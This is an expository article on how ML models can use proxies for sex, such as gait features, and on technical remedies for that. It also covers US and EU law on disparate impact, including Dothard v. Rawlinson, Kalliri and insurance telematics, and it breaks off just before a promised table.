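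### Strengthening and weakening the encoding

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, varied how strongly a model encoded an attribute and checked whether its fairness changed too. They added a second output that predicted age. During training, this output could push the shared part of the network towards encoding age or away from it. They trained five models at each of 25 strengths of this push, 125 in all, and measured how much each model's true and false positive rates varied with age.

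The table shows the rank correlation between a model's error in predicting age and its unfairness. A negative correlation means that models that encoded age less well tended to be fairer.

| Task and training data | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs, original data | −0.224 | 0.016 |
| The same, with age more closely tied to disease | −0.668 | Below 0.001 |
| The same, with ages balanced | 0.116 | 0.218 |
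| Acne | −0.177 | 0.075 |

How strongly a model encoded age was, on its own, a poor guide to its fairness. Among models that predicted age with an average error of about nine years, performance varied by 1.6% per decade of age when the training data were balanced and by 47% when the data linked age to disease.

Brown and colleagues conclude that age encoding does not explain the acne model's large age gap. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the acne correlation is almost as large as the one for the original X-ray data, though only the X-ray correlation is significant at the usual 0.05 level. The test also measures a family of retrained models, so it can't directly show what a model already in use is doing.

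Some differences in error rates between groups disappear without any change to the model. In one of Glocker and colleagues' datasets, the model wrongly labelled 23% of Black patients with an abnormality as having no findings, compared with 20% of White patients. When the researchers resampled the test patients so that the groups had similar ages and rates of disease, both figures were 20%. But the model still detected fluid around the lungs in 72% of Black patients who had it, compared with 78% of White patients.

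Researchers disagree about how far these results apply to other models. Glocker and colleagues saw no obvious separation by sex in the main directions of variation in their disease model's representation. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* reports clear differences between men and women in all four main directions in a different network. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* covers X-rays, eye images and skin images, and concludes that encoding this information does lead to fairness gaps. A developer therefore needs to test each model and task separately.

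### Applying these tests to gait models

The sensor experiments by Lim and D'Souza and by Odonga and colleagues give only indirect evidence of proxy use, because they compared models trained in different ways instead of removing information about sex from one trained model.

An erasure test would suit a ready-made wearable model such as Apple's, which Erturk and colleagues evaluated on 57 health-related tasks. Sex can be recovered almost perfectly from the model's representation, but the chest X-ray results show that this does not necessarily mean a prediction of, say, sleep quality uses it. A tester could erase sex from the representation and check, for each task, whether the predictions and the error gap between men and women change.

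The load model needs a different approach because it uses nine hand-chosen features and has no learned representation. A tester could obscure sex in those features, keep the trained random forest fixed, and compare each person's predicted loads before and after. Everyone carried the same loads, so sex and load are not correlated in this data, and obscuring sex would not remove load information through such a correlation. Combinations of features could still reveal sex, and a test on 22 people would give only a rough answer.

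### What would this person's walk have been?

Causal definitions start from a different question, whether a prediction would have changed if the person's sex had been different. Kusner and colleagues call a prediction counterfactually fair if its distribution would stay the same:

P(Ŷ with A set to a = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ with A set to a′ = y | X = x, A = a)

The tester first has to draw up a causal model of how sex affects each feature. They use it to infer a person's background traits from that person's data, then change sex in the causal model, recalculate the features that depend on sex and run the prediction again.

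Even for height, the result depends on assumptions that cannot be checked against data, because nobody can observe the same person growing up as both a woman and a man. Take a woman of 170.2 centimetres, one standard deviation above the average for the female students in Bruening and colleagues' study. The male version of her would be 170.2 centimetres tall if he kept her height, 186.1 if he were also 5.4 centimetres above the average for his sex, and 186.5 if he ranked as high among the men as she does among the women.

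Counterfactuals are even harder to construct for gait, because researchers have not settled how much of the difference between how men and women walk comes from anatomy and how much from habit. Changing only the person's pelvis would produce a different walk from changing their upbringing as well, so a model could be fair under one counterfactual and unfair under the other.

Kilbertus and colleagues, in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017), avoid part of this difficulty by intervening on the proxy instead of on sex. By their definition, a model has no proxy discrimination if the distribution of its predictions stays the same whatever value the proxy is set to. An experimenter can set some gait features, for example by having the same person walk at several treadmill speeds or in different shoes, but cannot set the width of the pelvis. They also allow for "resolving" variables,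 which sex may influence in a way that people accept as legitimate, such as strength when a job requires it.

Yeom and colleagues use a similar rule for exempt inputs, but they don't need a causal model because they treat any association with the attribute as suspect. When they exempted gang membership in the Chicago model, every remaining proxy had an association with race below 0.033. The calculation doesn't show whether gang membership deserves the exemption, which is a moral and legal judgement.

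### Explaining a single decision

Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, use logic to examine one decision at a time. They look for a minimal set of facts about a person that guarantees the same decision for anyone who shares them. Software finds such a set by dropping each fact in turn and restoring it only if the decision could change without it.

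Sonna and Grastien give the example of Yahya, a man whom a small neural network classified as a good credit risk. Five facts guaranteed this result, including that he was single and wanted the loan for a car, but his gender was not one of them. The data contained no single woman who wanted a loan for a car, so the five facts could apply only to men. Sonna and Grastien count this as proxy discrimination, even though changing Yahya's recorded gender would not change the decision.

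They then ask whether an equally suitable woman would get the same result. They build a matching explanation for women, with the same facts about age, savings and the length of the last loan, and find that it also leads to a good rating. They therefore judge the decision fair and conclude that a fair decision may sometimes have to rely on the protected attribute or its proxies.

The method is a proof of concept for features with yes-or-no values. It depends on rules that have no exceptions in the data, such as that no single woman has a car loan, and such a rule may hold only because the dataset is small. Gait measurements rarely provide such rules, because almost any step length or hip angle found in men is also found in some women. Someone must also decide which female walk is equivalent to a given male one, which brings back the counterfactual problem.

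### When using a proxy is harmless or helpful

All of these tests can detect that a model uses the information without showing that this does harm. Datta and colleagues leave that judgment to a person, who might accept joblessness as a factor in a credit decision even though it is associated with gender. Brown and colleagues propose a more specific rule for medicine. They call the use of an attribute a shortcut if it makes a model less fair without considerably improving its performance. Their rule allows a model to use age where age affects the risk of disease, but the developer has to decide how much improvement is considerable.

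A proxy can help when the same reading means different things for men and women. In the earlier sway example, step length served as a proxy for sex and reduced the average error. An erasure test would detect that the model used information about sex, but removing that information would make the estimates worse on average for both groups.

The proxy does not help everyone. When a woman carries 10 kilograms, the model estimates 12 if she takes short steps but 18 if she takes long ones. With long steps, the error is 8 kilograms, compared with 5 without the proxy. Men with short steps get an equally large error in the other direction, because the model estimates 12 kilograms when they carry 20. Comparing only the averages for men and women would miss these errors, so a tester should also check the errors for people whose build or movement is unusual for their sex.

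## What works better than deleting the attribute?

The best remedy depends on why the model treats the groups differently. If it infers sex from other features and reproduces a gap in past outcomes, a developer can average sex out of its predictions. If the same movement means different things in women and men, the model needs more information about each person, such as their sex or a short personal calibration. Deleting the proxies along with the attribute works poorly for gait, because so many measurements contain information about the attribute.

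### Deleting or altering proxy features

Deleting a proxy also discards any other information it contributes to a prediction. Sharma measured this loss in a model that predicts whether Californians earn more than $50,000. Education was a proxy for the census group "some other race alone", which made up about 12% of people overall but 29% of those without a high-school diploma. Removing education lowered the model's AUROC from 0.896 to 0.887.

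Sharma's alternative is to alter the feature. For example, a lender could cap the recorded length of credit histories so that very long ones no longer reveal a customer's age. The general method learns a correction g for each person from that person's other features:

Adjusted value = original value + g(other features)

Training chooses g to minimise

M² + λ × average of g²

M approximates the largest share of group members in any region of the feature's values, and λ sets the penalty for large corrections. Training requires data on group membership, but using the adjusted feature afterwards does not. The table shows the method's results for education.

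| Version of the feature | Largest share of the group in any region | AUROC gained over removal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.29 | 0.010 |
| With strong random noise | 0.20 | 0.000 |
| Adjusted (λ = 0.05) | 0.16 | 0.008 |
| Removed | 0.11 | 0 |

The adjusted feature kept about three-quarters of education's contribution and revealed much less about group membership on its own. But the income model also receives the other features, and the correction depends only on those. A flexible enough model could therefore learn the correction and undo it to recover the original education level. Together, the features still reveal as much about group membership as before.

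This makes the method a poor fit for gait data. In the earlier example, each of the nine independent movement features passed Sharma's test, so the adjuster would not alter any of them, even though together they predicted sex with an AUROC of about 0.955. A developer who deleted features instead would have to remove seven of the nine to bring the AUROC below 0.8, leaving only two to predict the load.

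### Why gait data resist anonymisation

Real recordings contain even more overlapping information. In *Understanding Person Identification through Gait* (2022), Hanisch, Muschter and colleagues studied how to anonymise a person's walk, for example before a company uses it to animate an avatar. They used recordings of 57 young adults, each wearing 62 reflective markers. They removed one kind of information at a time, retrained a classifier on the rest and tested whether it could still recognise the sex of new people.

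Removing the head, torso, hips or arms did not change accuracy, and removing the legs lowered it only slightly. The legs alone worked as well as the whole body. A single average pose, with no movement, was almost as informative as the full recording, so body build alone reveals a lot. When the researchers kept only the movement and smoothed it, the classifier was still right about 90% of the time.

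Discarding the leading digits of every marker position was the only type of change that, applied alone, reduced sex recognition to the level of guessing, with accuracy falling to 45%. But it also ruined the walk, which 22 raters typically gave the lowest possible score for naturalness. A load model can use data from an unnatural-looking walk, but only if the data still show how the body responds to a box, and data this damaged probably would not.

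Hanisch and colleagues also warn that someone could smooth away random noise or reconstruct missing markers from the remaining ones. Their test sets contained only about 14 people each, so one misclassified person could change the accuracy by about 7 percentage points. A better classifier might also recover more information than theirs.

### Training a network to separate sex from load

A network can also learn which aspects of movement to ignore. Rahman and colleagues designed one to estimate load, using 4,046 gait cycles from 12 men and 10 women. The participants carried boxes of 4.5, 13.6 and 22.7 kilograms along a corridor in the left hand, in the right hand, with both hands at the side and with both hands in front.

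The design starts from a variational autoencoder. An encoder condenses each gait cycle into 16 numbers, and a decoder tries to reconstruct the recording from them. During training, the encoder produces an average and a spread for each number, and the network draws a random value from that range. Rahman and colleagues used two encoders. One produces a list z, from which the network predicts the load, and the other produces a list u, from which it predicts sex. Training minimises the sum of three terms:

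Loss = L(reconstruct) + β₁ × L(predict) + β₂ × L(separate)

1. L(reconstruct) measures how badly the decoder reconstructs the recording from z and u together. It also penalises lists that stray far from a standard normal distribution.
2. L(predict) adds the error in predicting the load from z to the error in predicting sex from u. This pushes information about the load into z and information about sex into u.
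3. L(separate) is the negative of two other errors, those made in predicting sex from z and the load from u. Because of the minus sign, training makes these errors larger, which is meant to keep sex out of z and the load out of u.

The weights β₁ and β₂ set the importance of the second and third terms. Once trained, the model uses only z to estimate the load, so a worker's sex is needed for training but not for prediction.

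The researchers trained this model and four others on data with five proportions of women, from 10% to 90%. The table shows the average error of four of the models and the proportions at which the errors for men and women differed significantly.

| Model | Average error (kg) | Women's errors larger | Men's errors larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 6.13 | 10% women | 70% and 90% women |
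| Random forest | 4.89 | 10% women | 70% and 90% women |
| Autoencoder with one encoder | 4.17 | None | 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% women |
| Autoencoder with two encoders | 3.42 | 10% women | 70% women |

The fifth model, a support vector machine, had larger errors for men when women made up 50%, 70% or 90% of the data. With balanced data, the gap between men's and women's errors was 0.50 kilograms.

Everyone carried the three boxes equally often, so a model that always predicted 13.6 kilograms would have an average error of about 6.1 kilograms. Nearest neighbours did no better, but the two-encoder model reduced the error by 44%. At all five proportions, it also had the smallest underestimation and overestimation gaps and came closest to statistical parity.

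### Does the network really ignore sex?

The two-encoder model reduced the differences between men and women but did not eliminate them. Its error gap remained significant at two of the five proportions, compared with three for the random forest. When women made up 10% of the data, its gap had a lower p-value than the random forest's (0.007 compared with 0.044). The model's errors also varied less, which makes a small gap easier to detect, so the lower p-value does not mean that the gap was larger. Chance probably affected these results too, because the gap was significant with 70% women but not with 90%, although the greater imbalance should have made it worse.

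Rahman and colleagues' evidence that z contains no information about sex is a t-SNE plot, which arranges long lists of numbers on a flat map so that similar lists lie close together. The points formed groups by box weight but not by sex. Such a plot can miss information that a classifier would find. In the earlier two-number example, subtracting one number from the other revealed everyone's sex, but differences in load were much larger and would dominate a plot. Training a probe to predict sex from z would have been a more direct test, but Rahman and colleagues did not report doing this.

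The third term of the loss also has a weakness, because it favors a z that makes the sex classifier wrong over one that leaves it guessing. The classifier's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the true sex, which is 0.69 for a 50–50 guess but 4.6 when that probability is 1%. Training can therefore gain more from a list that makes every woman look like a man, and every man like a woman, than from one without any information about sex. Reversing the classifier's answers would then give everyone's true sex. There is no sign of this in the plot, but only a newly trained probe could rule it out.

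It is also unclear why the two-encoder model was more accurate. Men and women carried the same loads, so knowing a person's sex could only have helped the model interpret the movement, and hiding it should have made the estimates worse or left them unchanged. The network may have found movements that respond to load in the same way in both sexes, or the additional training tasks may have stopped it from memorising the few people in the data. Training the same two encoders without the third term would show whether the separation itself helped.

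All five models tended to predict lighter loads for women than for men, the opposite of what Lim and D'Souza found in 2019. A fixed correction that raised men's estimates would have helped in their study but widened the gap for these five models, so developers need to measure the direction of the error for each model.

### Giving the model the attribute

In the sway example, a model that receives sex as an input can use a slope of 1 for women and 2 for men and make no errors.

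Separate cut-offs for each sex can also prevent errors when the output is a yes-or-no warning. Suppose the employer keeps the single line, which estimates the load as 1.2 times the change in sway, and wants a warning for every 20-kilogram box. The estimates for the light and heavy boxes are 12 and 24 kilograms for women, and 6 and 12 for men. A cut-off of 18 kilograms catches the women's heavy boxes but misses the men's, while a cut-off of 9 catches every heavy box but also flags the women's light ones. Using 18 for women and 9 for men classifies every box correctly.

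Fully separate models are each trained on only part of the data, and in Lim and D'Souza's study they helped only the women. Separate cut-offs don't reduce the training data, but their benefit depends on how fairness is measured. In the Parkinson's study, they improved the equalized-odds ratio but worsened the parity ratio.

Each of these remedies requires every person's sex at the time of prediction. They also let the model learn the full gap between men's and women's past outcomes. In the work-score example, a model given sex as an input would predict 40 for every woman and 60 for every man.

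### Averaging over the population

Insurance researchers have developed a way to learn from sex without using a customer's own sex to set the price. As *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) explains, Lindholm and colleagues proposed it in 2022 to prevent both direct discrimination and discrimination through proxies. A model first learns what to predict for a woman and for a man with each set of features. The final prediction is the average of the two, weighted by the share of each sex in the population:

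Averaged prediction = Σₐ E[Y | X, A = a] × P(A = a)

This formula differs from the best prediction without sex only in the last term, which was P(A = a | X) in that prediction. A person's features no longer affect the weights, so the model can't give someone a more "male" prediction because they take long steps. If the features X already contain everything that sex could add to the prediction, the two formulas give the same result. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022) gives an example of this, where leaving out the attribute causes no indirect discrimination.

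In the work-score example, averaging gives everyone 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 60 = 50, which closes the 7.2-point gap. Deleting step length would also close it, but averaging preserves any connection between step length and work within each sex. Suppose the right predictions were 38 for women with short steps and 42 for women with long steps, and 58 and 62 for men. The averaged predictions would be 48 for short steps and 52 for long steps. Because more men than women take long steps, the men's average would still be 2.4 points higher, so averaging does not guarantee statistical parity.

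The same method fails in the sway example. The average of the two slopes is 1.5, so the model estimates a 20-kilogram load as 30 kilograms for a woman and 15 for a man. The woman's estimate is the average of the correct 20 kilograms and the 40 kilograms that the same change in sway would indicate in a man, although nobody in the data carried 40 kilograms.

The table compares the options in both examples. Step length is the proxy, and it matches sex 80% of the time. The load errors are for the best possible model of each kind.

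| Remedy | Gap in predicted work scores | Average load error (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out sex and step length | 0 | 2.5 |
| Leave out sex only | 7.2 | 1.6 |
| Include sex | 20 | 0 |
| Average over the population | 0 | 5.6 |

Including sex produces the most accurate load estimates but the largest gap in work scores. Averaging closes that gap but gives the least accurate load estimates. A developer who does not know the cause of a disparity could therefore easily choose the wrong remedy.

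The choice of weights matters too. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) calls the population shares the most natural choice but allows others, for example to make prices correct on average. In a warehouse where 90% of workers are men, population shares would give a slope of 1.9, and a woman's 20-kilogram load would be estimated at 38 kilograms. No fixed blend of the slopes would be right for both sexes. *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) describes a newer rule that also blends the two groups' prices, although its price for the riskiest customers exceeds even the riskier group's price.

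### Calibrating the model to each person

When the same reading means different things for different people, the model needs data on how each person responds to a load. Sex is only a rough guide to that, but a short calibration can measure it directly. In the sway example, each worker could carry a known 10-kilogram box once. If their sway changed by 10%, their slope would be 1 kilogram per percent, and if it changed by 5%, their slope would be 2. The model could then estimate every later load correctly without using anyone's sex.

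The best evidence for calibrating a model to each user comes from Eddy and colleagues' study of hand gestures, in which a few examples from each new user closed the accuracy gap between men and women. Neither load study tested calibration. The unloaded walks in Lim and D'Souza's study show how each person normally moves but not how they respond to weight. Rahman and colleagues suggest future work on few-shot learning, in which a model adapts to new conditions from a handful of examples. Calibration takes time, and workers might need to repeat it if fatigue, injury or different shoes change how they respond to weight.

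### When nobody has recorded the attribute

Testing or correcting a model for sex differences is harder when the developer doesn't know anyone's sex. A common solution is to guess each person's sex from the other features and make predictions fair between the guessed groups. Generali Lince and colleagues proved that predictions can be completely independent of the guessed attribute and still depend on the true one.

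Their proof uses a counterexample, adapted here to 100 women and 100 men. A developer guesses that everyone with a low reading is a woman and everyone else is a man. The developer then ranks people within each guessed group by their reading and gives the top half of each group the higher predictions, so that both groups have the same distribution of predictions.

| Reading | Women | Men | Guess | Higher predictions go to |
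|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80 | 0 | Woman | 40 of the women |
| Middle | 0 | 60 | Man | Nobody |
| High | 20 | 40 | Man | All 20 women and 40 men |

The model gives a higher prediction to 40 of the 80 people guessed to be women and 60 of the 120 guessed to be men, which is half of each group. But when people are grouped by their actual sex, 60 of the 100 women and 40 of the 100 men get one. The parity ratio is therefore only 0.67, even though the guess was right for 90% of people.

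In a second counterexample, developers design a correction for the true attribute but apply it with a guessed one. One group's readings are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the other's from 0.5 to 1. Half of each group would receive predictions in the upper half of the range if the correction used the true attribute, but with the guess, only 25% of the first group do, compared with 50% of the second.

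Probabilities can work better than yes-or-no guesses. In *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness*, Diana, Gill and colleagues (2022) estimate the share of women who are selected by adding up each selected person's probability of being a woman, then dividing by the same sum for the whole population. In the table, this probability is 1 for low readings, 0 for middle ones and 1/3 for high ones. The estimate is therefore (40 × 1 + 60 × 1/3) / 100 = 60%, which is exactly right and shows the gap that the guesses hid.

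Diana and colleagues show that this always works for selection rates if the probabilities are correct. The probabilities can be wrong for individuals, as long as they are right on average within each set of people that a model might select. An organisation that has recorded people's sex could therefore train the estimator, and others could use it without collecting that information.

Estimating error rates requires a stronger condition. The method gives the right answer if, among people with the same features, the true label does not depend on sex. The sway example violates this condition. Suppose a model calls every change of 10% or more a heavy load. It misclassifies women's light boxes and gets everything else right, so the error rate is 50% for women and 0% for men. People with a 10% change are equally likely to be women or men, so the method splits the errors equally between the sexes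 and reports 25% for each. The method would miss an error gap that gait models can have, so the developer needs the true sex of at least a sample of people.

Generali Lince and colleagues developed another method for achieving statistical parity when sex is unavailable at prediction time. For each person, it calculates the predicted outcome and how strongly the features indicate one group or the other. On data about law students and crime, it matched or outperformed earlier methods that also worked without the attribute. They point out that the most accurate fair predictor of this kind implicitly infers the attribute. A test that flags any use of a proxy would therefore flag this correction too.

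### What corrections cost, and who bears the cost

One objection to correcting a model is that its predictions become less accurate, which is unavoidable if the true outcomes differ between groups and the goal is statistical parity. When sex is available, the most accurate way to achieve exact parity is to find each person's rank within their own group and average the two groups' predictions at that rank. Suppose women's predictions are spread evenly between 30 and 50 and men's between 50 and 70, with equal numbers of each. A woman at 48 and a man at 68 both rank above 90% of their group, so both receive 58. If the original predictions were correct, every new prediction is wrong by 10 points.

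A developer can lose less accuracy by accepting some disparity. Generali Lince and colleagues compare two ways to do this. The first partly corrects everyone's predictions, so a half-strength correction would give the woman 53 and the man 63. The second fully corrects some people's predictions and leaves the rest unchanged. They associate the first with an egalitarian view, in which everyone shares the burden, and the second with the aim of equality for as many people as possible. In their experiments, the first usually achieved a better balance between accuracy and fairness.

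The loss of accuracy may also be misleading if the labels are biased. If women's true work scores averaged 60, like the men's, but prejudiced supervisors had recorded an average of 40, the model that seemed accurate would underrate women by 20 points on average. Averaging over the population would halve this error but would also underrate men by 10 points. Correcting the labels would be better than either, if the employer could find out the true scores.

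Accuracy and fairness need not conflict when the problem is a difference in error between groups. In the sway example, including sex improves the estimates for both groups, and Rahman and colleagues' fairest model was also their most accurate.

Another objection is that a correction based on group averages can harm people who differ from their group. Suppose a man responds to weight as most women do, so a 20-kilogram box changes his sway by 20%. A model designed for men would estimate his load at 40 kilograms, while the single line for everyone would give 24. Personal calibration would avoid this error by measuring his own response.

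A correction can also narrow a gap by making the model less accurate for the group it had predicted better. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, always predicting 13.6 kilograms would close every gap but give useless estimates. Developers should therefore compare each group's errors before and after a correction, as well as the difference between the groups.

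## Does the law require leaving the attribute out, and does it accept that as a defence?

Leaving sex out of a model helps an employer answer a claim that it treated someone worse because of their sex, which is usually illegal in both the United States and the European Union. Both also prohibit neutral rules that disadvantage far more women than men, unless the employer can justify them. Leaving sex out does not help answer a claim against such a rule, because a model that never receives anyone's sex can still have that effect. EU law requires insurers to leave sex out of individual prices, but developers in the EU can usually still record sex and age to test a model.

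### Treatment and results

US lawyers call the two kinds of discrimination disparate treatment and disparate impact. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on discrimination at work, refusing to hire a woman because she is a woman is disparate treatment. Disparate impact arises when a neutral requirement excludes one group much more often than another, whatever the employer intended.

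EU law makes a similar distinction. Direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation on grounds of sex. Indirect discrimination means applying an apparently neutral criterion that puts one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless the criterion has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it.

Claims of disparate treatment or direct discrimination depend on whether sex was a reason for the decision. This encourages employers to delete sex from a model's inputs, because they can then point to a list without it. Sharma describes how lenders sort variables into green, yellow and red lists and typically also remove those they identify as proxies, because deciding by proxy can count as disparate treatment too. Deletion does not protect an employer who chooses a proxy in order to exclude women, or one who uses a proxy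 that cannot be separated from the attribute. The EU's Court of Justice, for example, treats refusing to hire someone because she is pregnant as direct sex discrimination.

In a disparate impact or indirect discrimination case, the court compares how the rule affects each group, so leaving sex or age out of the inputs is not a defence. Using sex may be the best way to correct a gap between groups, but it may also expose the employer to a disparate treatment claim. In 1991 Congress banned employers from using different cut-offs for men and women on employment tests, which rules out one group-aware correction in hiring.

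Even so, US courts allow some decisions that take sex into account. In *Bauer v. Lynch* (2016), a federal appeals court considered an FBI fitness test that required 30 push-ups from male trainees and 14 from female ones. It overturned a ruling against the FBI and held that separate standards can be lawful if they reflect physical differences and are equally demanding for both sexes.

### Alabama's prison guards

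In the 1970s, Alabama required prison guards to be at least 5 feet 2 inches (157.5 centimetres) tall and to weigh at least 120 pounds (54.4 kilograms). The state rejected Dianne Rawlinson, a graduate in correctional psychology, because she weighed too little. She sued, and her case, *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), became a leading U.S. Supreme Court decision on body measurements in hiring.

National statistics showed that the height rule excluded 33.29% of women and 1.28% of men, and the weight rule 22.29% of women and 2.35% of men. Together the rules excluded 41.13% of women, so 14.45% (33.29 + 22.29 − 41.13) failed both. The lower court put the combined figure for men at less than 1%, which cannot be right, because the weight rule alone excluded 2.35%. The Supreme Court noted in a footnote that the true figure was probably between 2.35% and 3.63%, but that the difference was too small to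 matter.

Alabama objected that these figures covered the whole country, not just applicants. The Court accepted them because a woman who knew she was too short or too light might not apply. The same problem can affect an audit of a screening model. If the employer publishes its physical requirements, applicant data may understate how many people they exclude.

The Court applied a test with three steps:

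1. The person suing shows that the requirement selects people in a significantly discriminatory pattern.
2. The employer shows that the requirement is clearly related to the job.
3. The person suing can still win by showing that another method would serve the employer's legitimate interest without a similar discriminatory effect.

Alabama failed at the second step. It argued that guards need strength and that height and weight are related to strength, but offered no evidence of how much strength the job required or how well body size predicted strength. The Court suggested testing strength directly, which would measure "the person for the job and not the person in the abstract".

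In the same judgment that struck down a rule that did not mention sex, the Court upheld one that openly excluded women from guard jobs involving close contact with prisoners in men's maximum-security prisons. This closed about three-quarters of Alabama's guard jobs to women. Title VII has a narrow exception for jobs in which a person's sex is a genuine qualification, and the Court thought the state's prisons were so violent and understaffed that employing women in these jobs would endanger security. Justice Marshall objected that the state was using its own unconstitutional prison conditions to justify discrimination.

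### A height rule for Greek police

Greece once required male police recruits to be at least 1.70 metres tall and female recruits at least 1.65. It also limited women to 15% of places in the police schools. The country's highest administrative court found this quota unconstitutional in 1998, and a law passed in 2003 abolished it and required the same qualifications from both sexes. The government then raised the women's height minimum to 1.70 metres.

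This reform resembled removing sex from a model, because it replaced separate height thresholds for men and women with a single one. It also made entry harder for many women. In 2007 the police turned away Maria-Eleni Kalliri, who was 1.68 metres tall and would have met the old requirement for women.

In the Greek Council of State's *Αριθμός 18/2014* (2014), the judges disagreed about the new rule. Two members of the panel accepted that it was indirect discrimination but thought it was justified, because women would have to perform the same physically demanding duties as men. The presiding judge thought a common minimum could be lawful, but not one so high that it excluded an extremely large share of candidates.

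The question then went to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which held in *Kalliri* (2017) that the rule was not direct discrimination, because it treated all candidates identically. It was indirect discrimination unless Greece could justify it. The Court accepted that an effective police force was a legitimate aim, but doubted that the height rule was an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. Some police work, such as directing traffic, requires little physical force, and shorter people do not necessarily lack the strength for work that requires more. A physical test would also disadvantage women less. The Court noted that the Greek armed forces and coast guard set lower height minimums for women than for men.

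The Court left the decision to the Greek judges, who ruled against the government in 2021. *Kalliri follow-up* (Mitsopoulou, 2021) reports that the judges relied on data showing that 19% of young women were at least 1.70 metres tall, while 20% of men were shorter than that. The 1.70-metre minimum therefore excluded 81% of women, about four times the share of men. Women's average height was 1.63 metres. If their heights followed a normal distribution, about 40% would have met the old minimum of 1.65 metres, roughly twice as many as met the new one.

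The table compares the two countries' rules. The last column shows the share of women who qualify divided by the share of men who do, as in the parity ratio.

| Rule | Women excluded | Men excluded | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama, weight only | 22% | 2% | 0.80 |
| Alabama, height only | 33% | 1% | 0.68 |
| Alabama, height and weight | 41% | 2–4% | 0.60–0.61 |
| Greek police, height | 81% | 20% | 0.24 |

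Alabama's weight rule alone falls just below the 80% mark, at 79.6%. Combining it with the height rule produces a much larger disparity, so examining each rule separately would understate the effect on women.

### When is a physical proxy a legitimate measure?

Employers can argue that body size is an imperfect but useful guide to what a job requires. Justice Rehnquist agreed that Alabama had failed to prove its case, but he thought another employer might show that height and weight predict strength well enough. He also suggested that tall, heavy guards may help keep order because they look strong, an argument Alabama had not made in the lower court.

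Better evidence can change the result. According to Mitsopoulou's article, a German court in 2018 upheld a minimum height of 1.63 metres for police in North Rhine-Westphalia. The court relied on a scientific study that found this height necessary for most police duties. The German minimum was also 7 centimetres lower than the Greek one. Austrian lawyers commenting on the Greek case suggest that a height rule may be lawful if shorter people cannot operate essential equipment.

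Opponents reply that an employer who needs strength can measure strength. In Lower Saxony, for example, applicants shorter than 1.63 metres can still join the police if they pass a special sports test. A direct test may also exclude more women than men, because men are stronger on average, but it lets a strong short woman qualify. The employer would still have to show that the job requires that much strength.

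Lenders have had a similar debate about credit scores, which differ between demographic groups. Sharma notes that practitioners still accept the scores as legitimate and do not regard using them as disparate treatment. Some also argue that a lender need not adopt a fairer model if it predicts repayment less accurately and so fails to meet the lender's business objective. But the lender chooses that objective, which may be accuracy on biased past decisions.

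Age rules raise the same issue, but the law is more lenient with employers. In the United States, an employer can defend a neutral rule that disadvantages older workers by showing that the rule was based on a reasonable factor other than age. EU law even allows some explicit age limits. In 2014 the Court of Justice rejected a maximum age of 30 for local police recruits in the Spanish city of Oviedo, but in 2016 it accepted a maximum of 35 for Basque Country police recruits, whose duties were more physically demanding.

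These cases suggest how a court might treat a hiring model that predicts from an applicant's walk whether they can lift 20 kilograms. The employer would need evidence that the prediction works among women and among men separately. Without that evidence, the model might work only because it can detect sex from gait and men are stronger on average. Even a prediction that worked within each sex would be hard to defend, because the employer could ask applicants to lift a box. A gait model would be easier to justify for something that can't be tested directly at an interview, such as the risk of a back injury over several years.

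### US enforcement since 2025

The federal government has largely stopped pursuing disparate-impact claims. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing all laws and regulations that provide for disparate-impact liability. Later that year, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles complaints under Title VII, decided to close complaints based on disparate impact.

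The order did not change Title VII. Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991, and a president cannot repeal it by executive order. Workers can still sue their employers, and many states have similar laws. But private claims are expensive because workers must obtain data on how a requirement affects each group, and few people know that a model has rejected them or why. In late 2026, Sharma still described lending models as generally subject to both kinds of claim.

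Supporters of the order argue that disparate-impact liability pressures employers to balance their workforce by race or sex, which would itself be disparate treatment. Defenders of the older policy reply that employers rarely admit to discrimination and that neutral rules can exclude qualified people even when no one intends it. Intent is especially hard to prove when a model infers sex from movement, because the developer may not know that the model does so.

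### Does driving behaviour replace sex?

Insurance is a test of what happens when the law bans sex from a model and companies turn to data on how people move. A 2004 EU directive allowed countries to let insurers charge men and women different prices if accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor. Two individuals and a consumer organisation, Test-Achats, challenged Belgium's use of this exemption, according to FRA's *CJEU*. In March 2011 the Court of Justice struck down the exemption, with effect from 21 December 2012.

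Men's and women's average car insurance premiums still differed by £27 immediately after the change, according to a British price comparison site cited in Ledger Insights' *The impact of tech on insurance discrimination*. Insurers could still use mileage, occupation and type of car, all of which can differ between men and women. One new British company, "Drive Like a Girl", insured both sexes but required customers to install a device that recorded their driving. It said its name referred to a safer, smoother driving style.

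Researchers have asked whether such recordings, known as telematics, make a driver's sex unnecessary as a model input. In *Telematics and Gender Discrimination*, Ayuso, Guillen and Pérez-Marín studied how long it took drivers to have their first at-fault accident. Sex had a significant effect until they included the average distance driven per day. They concluded that men had more accidents largely because men drove more.

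Boucher and Pigeon (2024), in *Balancing Risk Assessment and Social Fairness*, tested many more driving variables, such as distance, hard braking and days of driving, on 100,000 artificial policies generated from a Canadian insurer's records. They compared a standard insurance model with gradient boosting and tried to replace age, sex, marital status, credit score and territory with the driving data. The driving data significantly reduced the need for age, sex and marital status when predicting how often drivers claimed and how much their claims cost. It also seemed to reduce the need for credit score and territory, but this effect was much weaker in the insurer's real data.

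These results have two possible explanations. Driving behaviour may cause accidents, in which case sex was only a rough substitute for it. Or the recordings may reveal a driver's sex, in which case the model still uses sex indirectly. The invented figures below show how both explanations can produce the same data. Suppose there are equal numbers of men and women, and that 90% of men and 10% of women often brake hard. The table shows yearly claims per 100 drivers.

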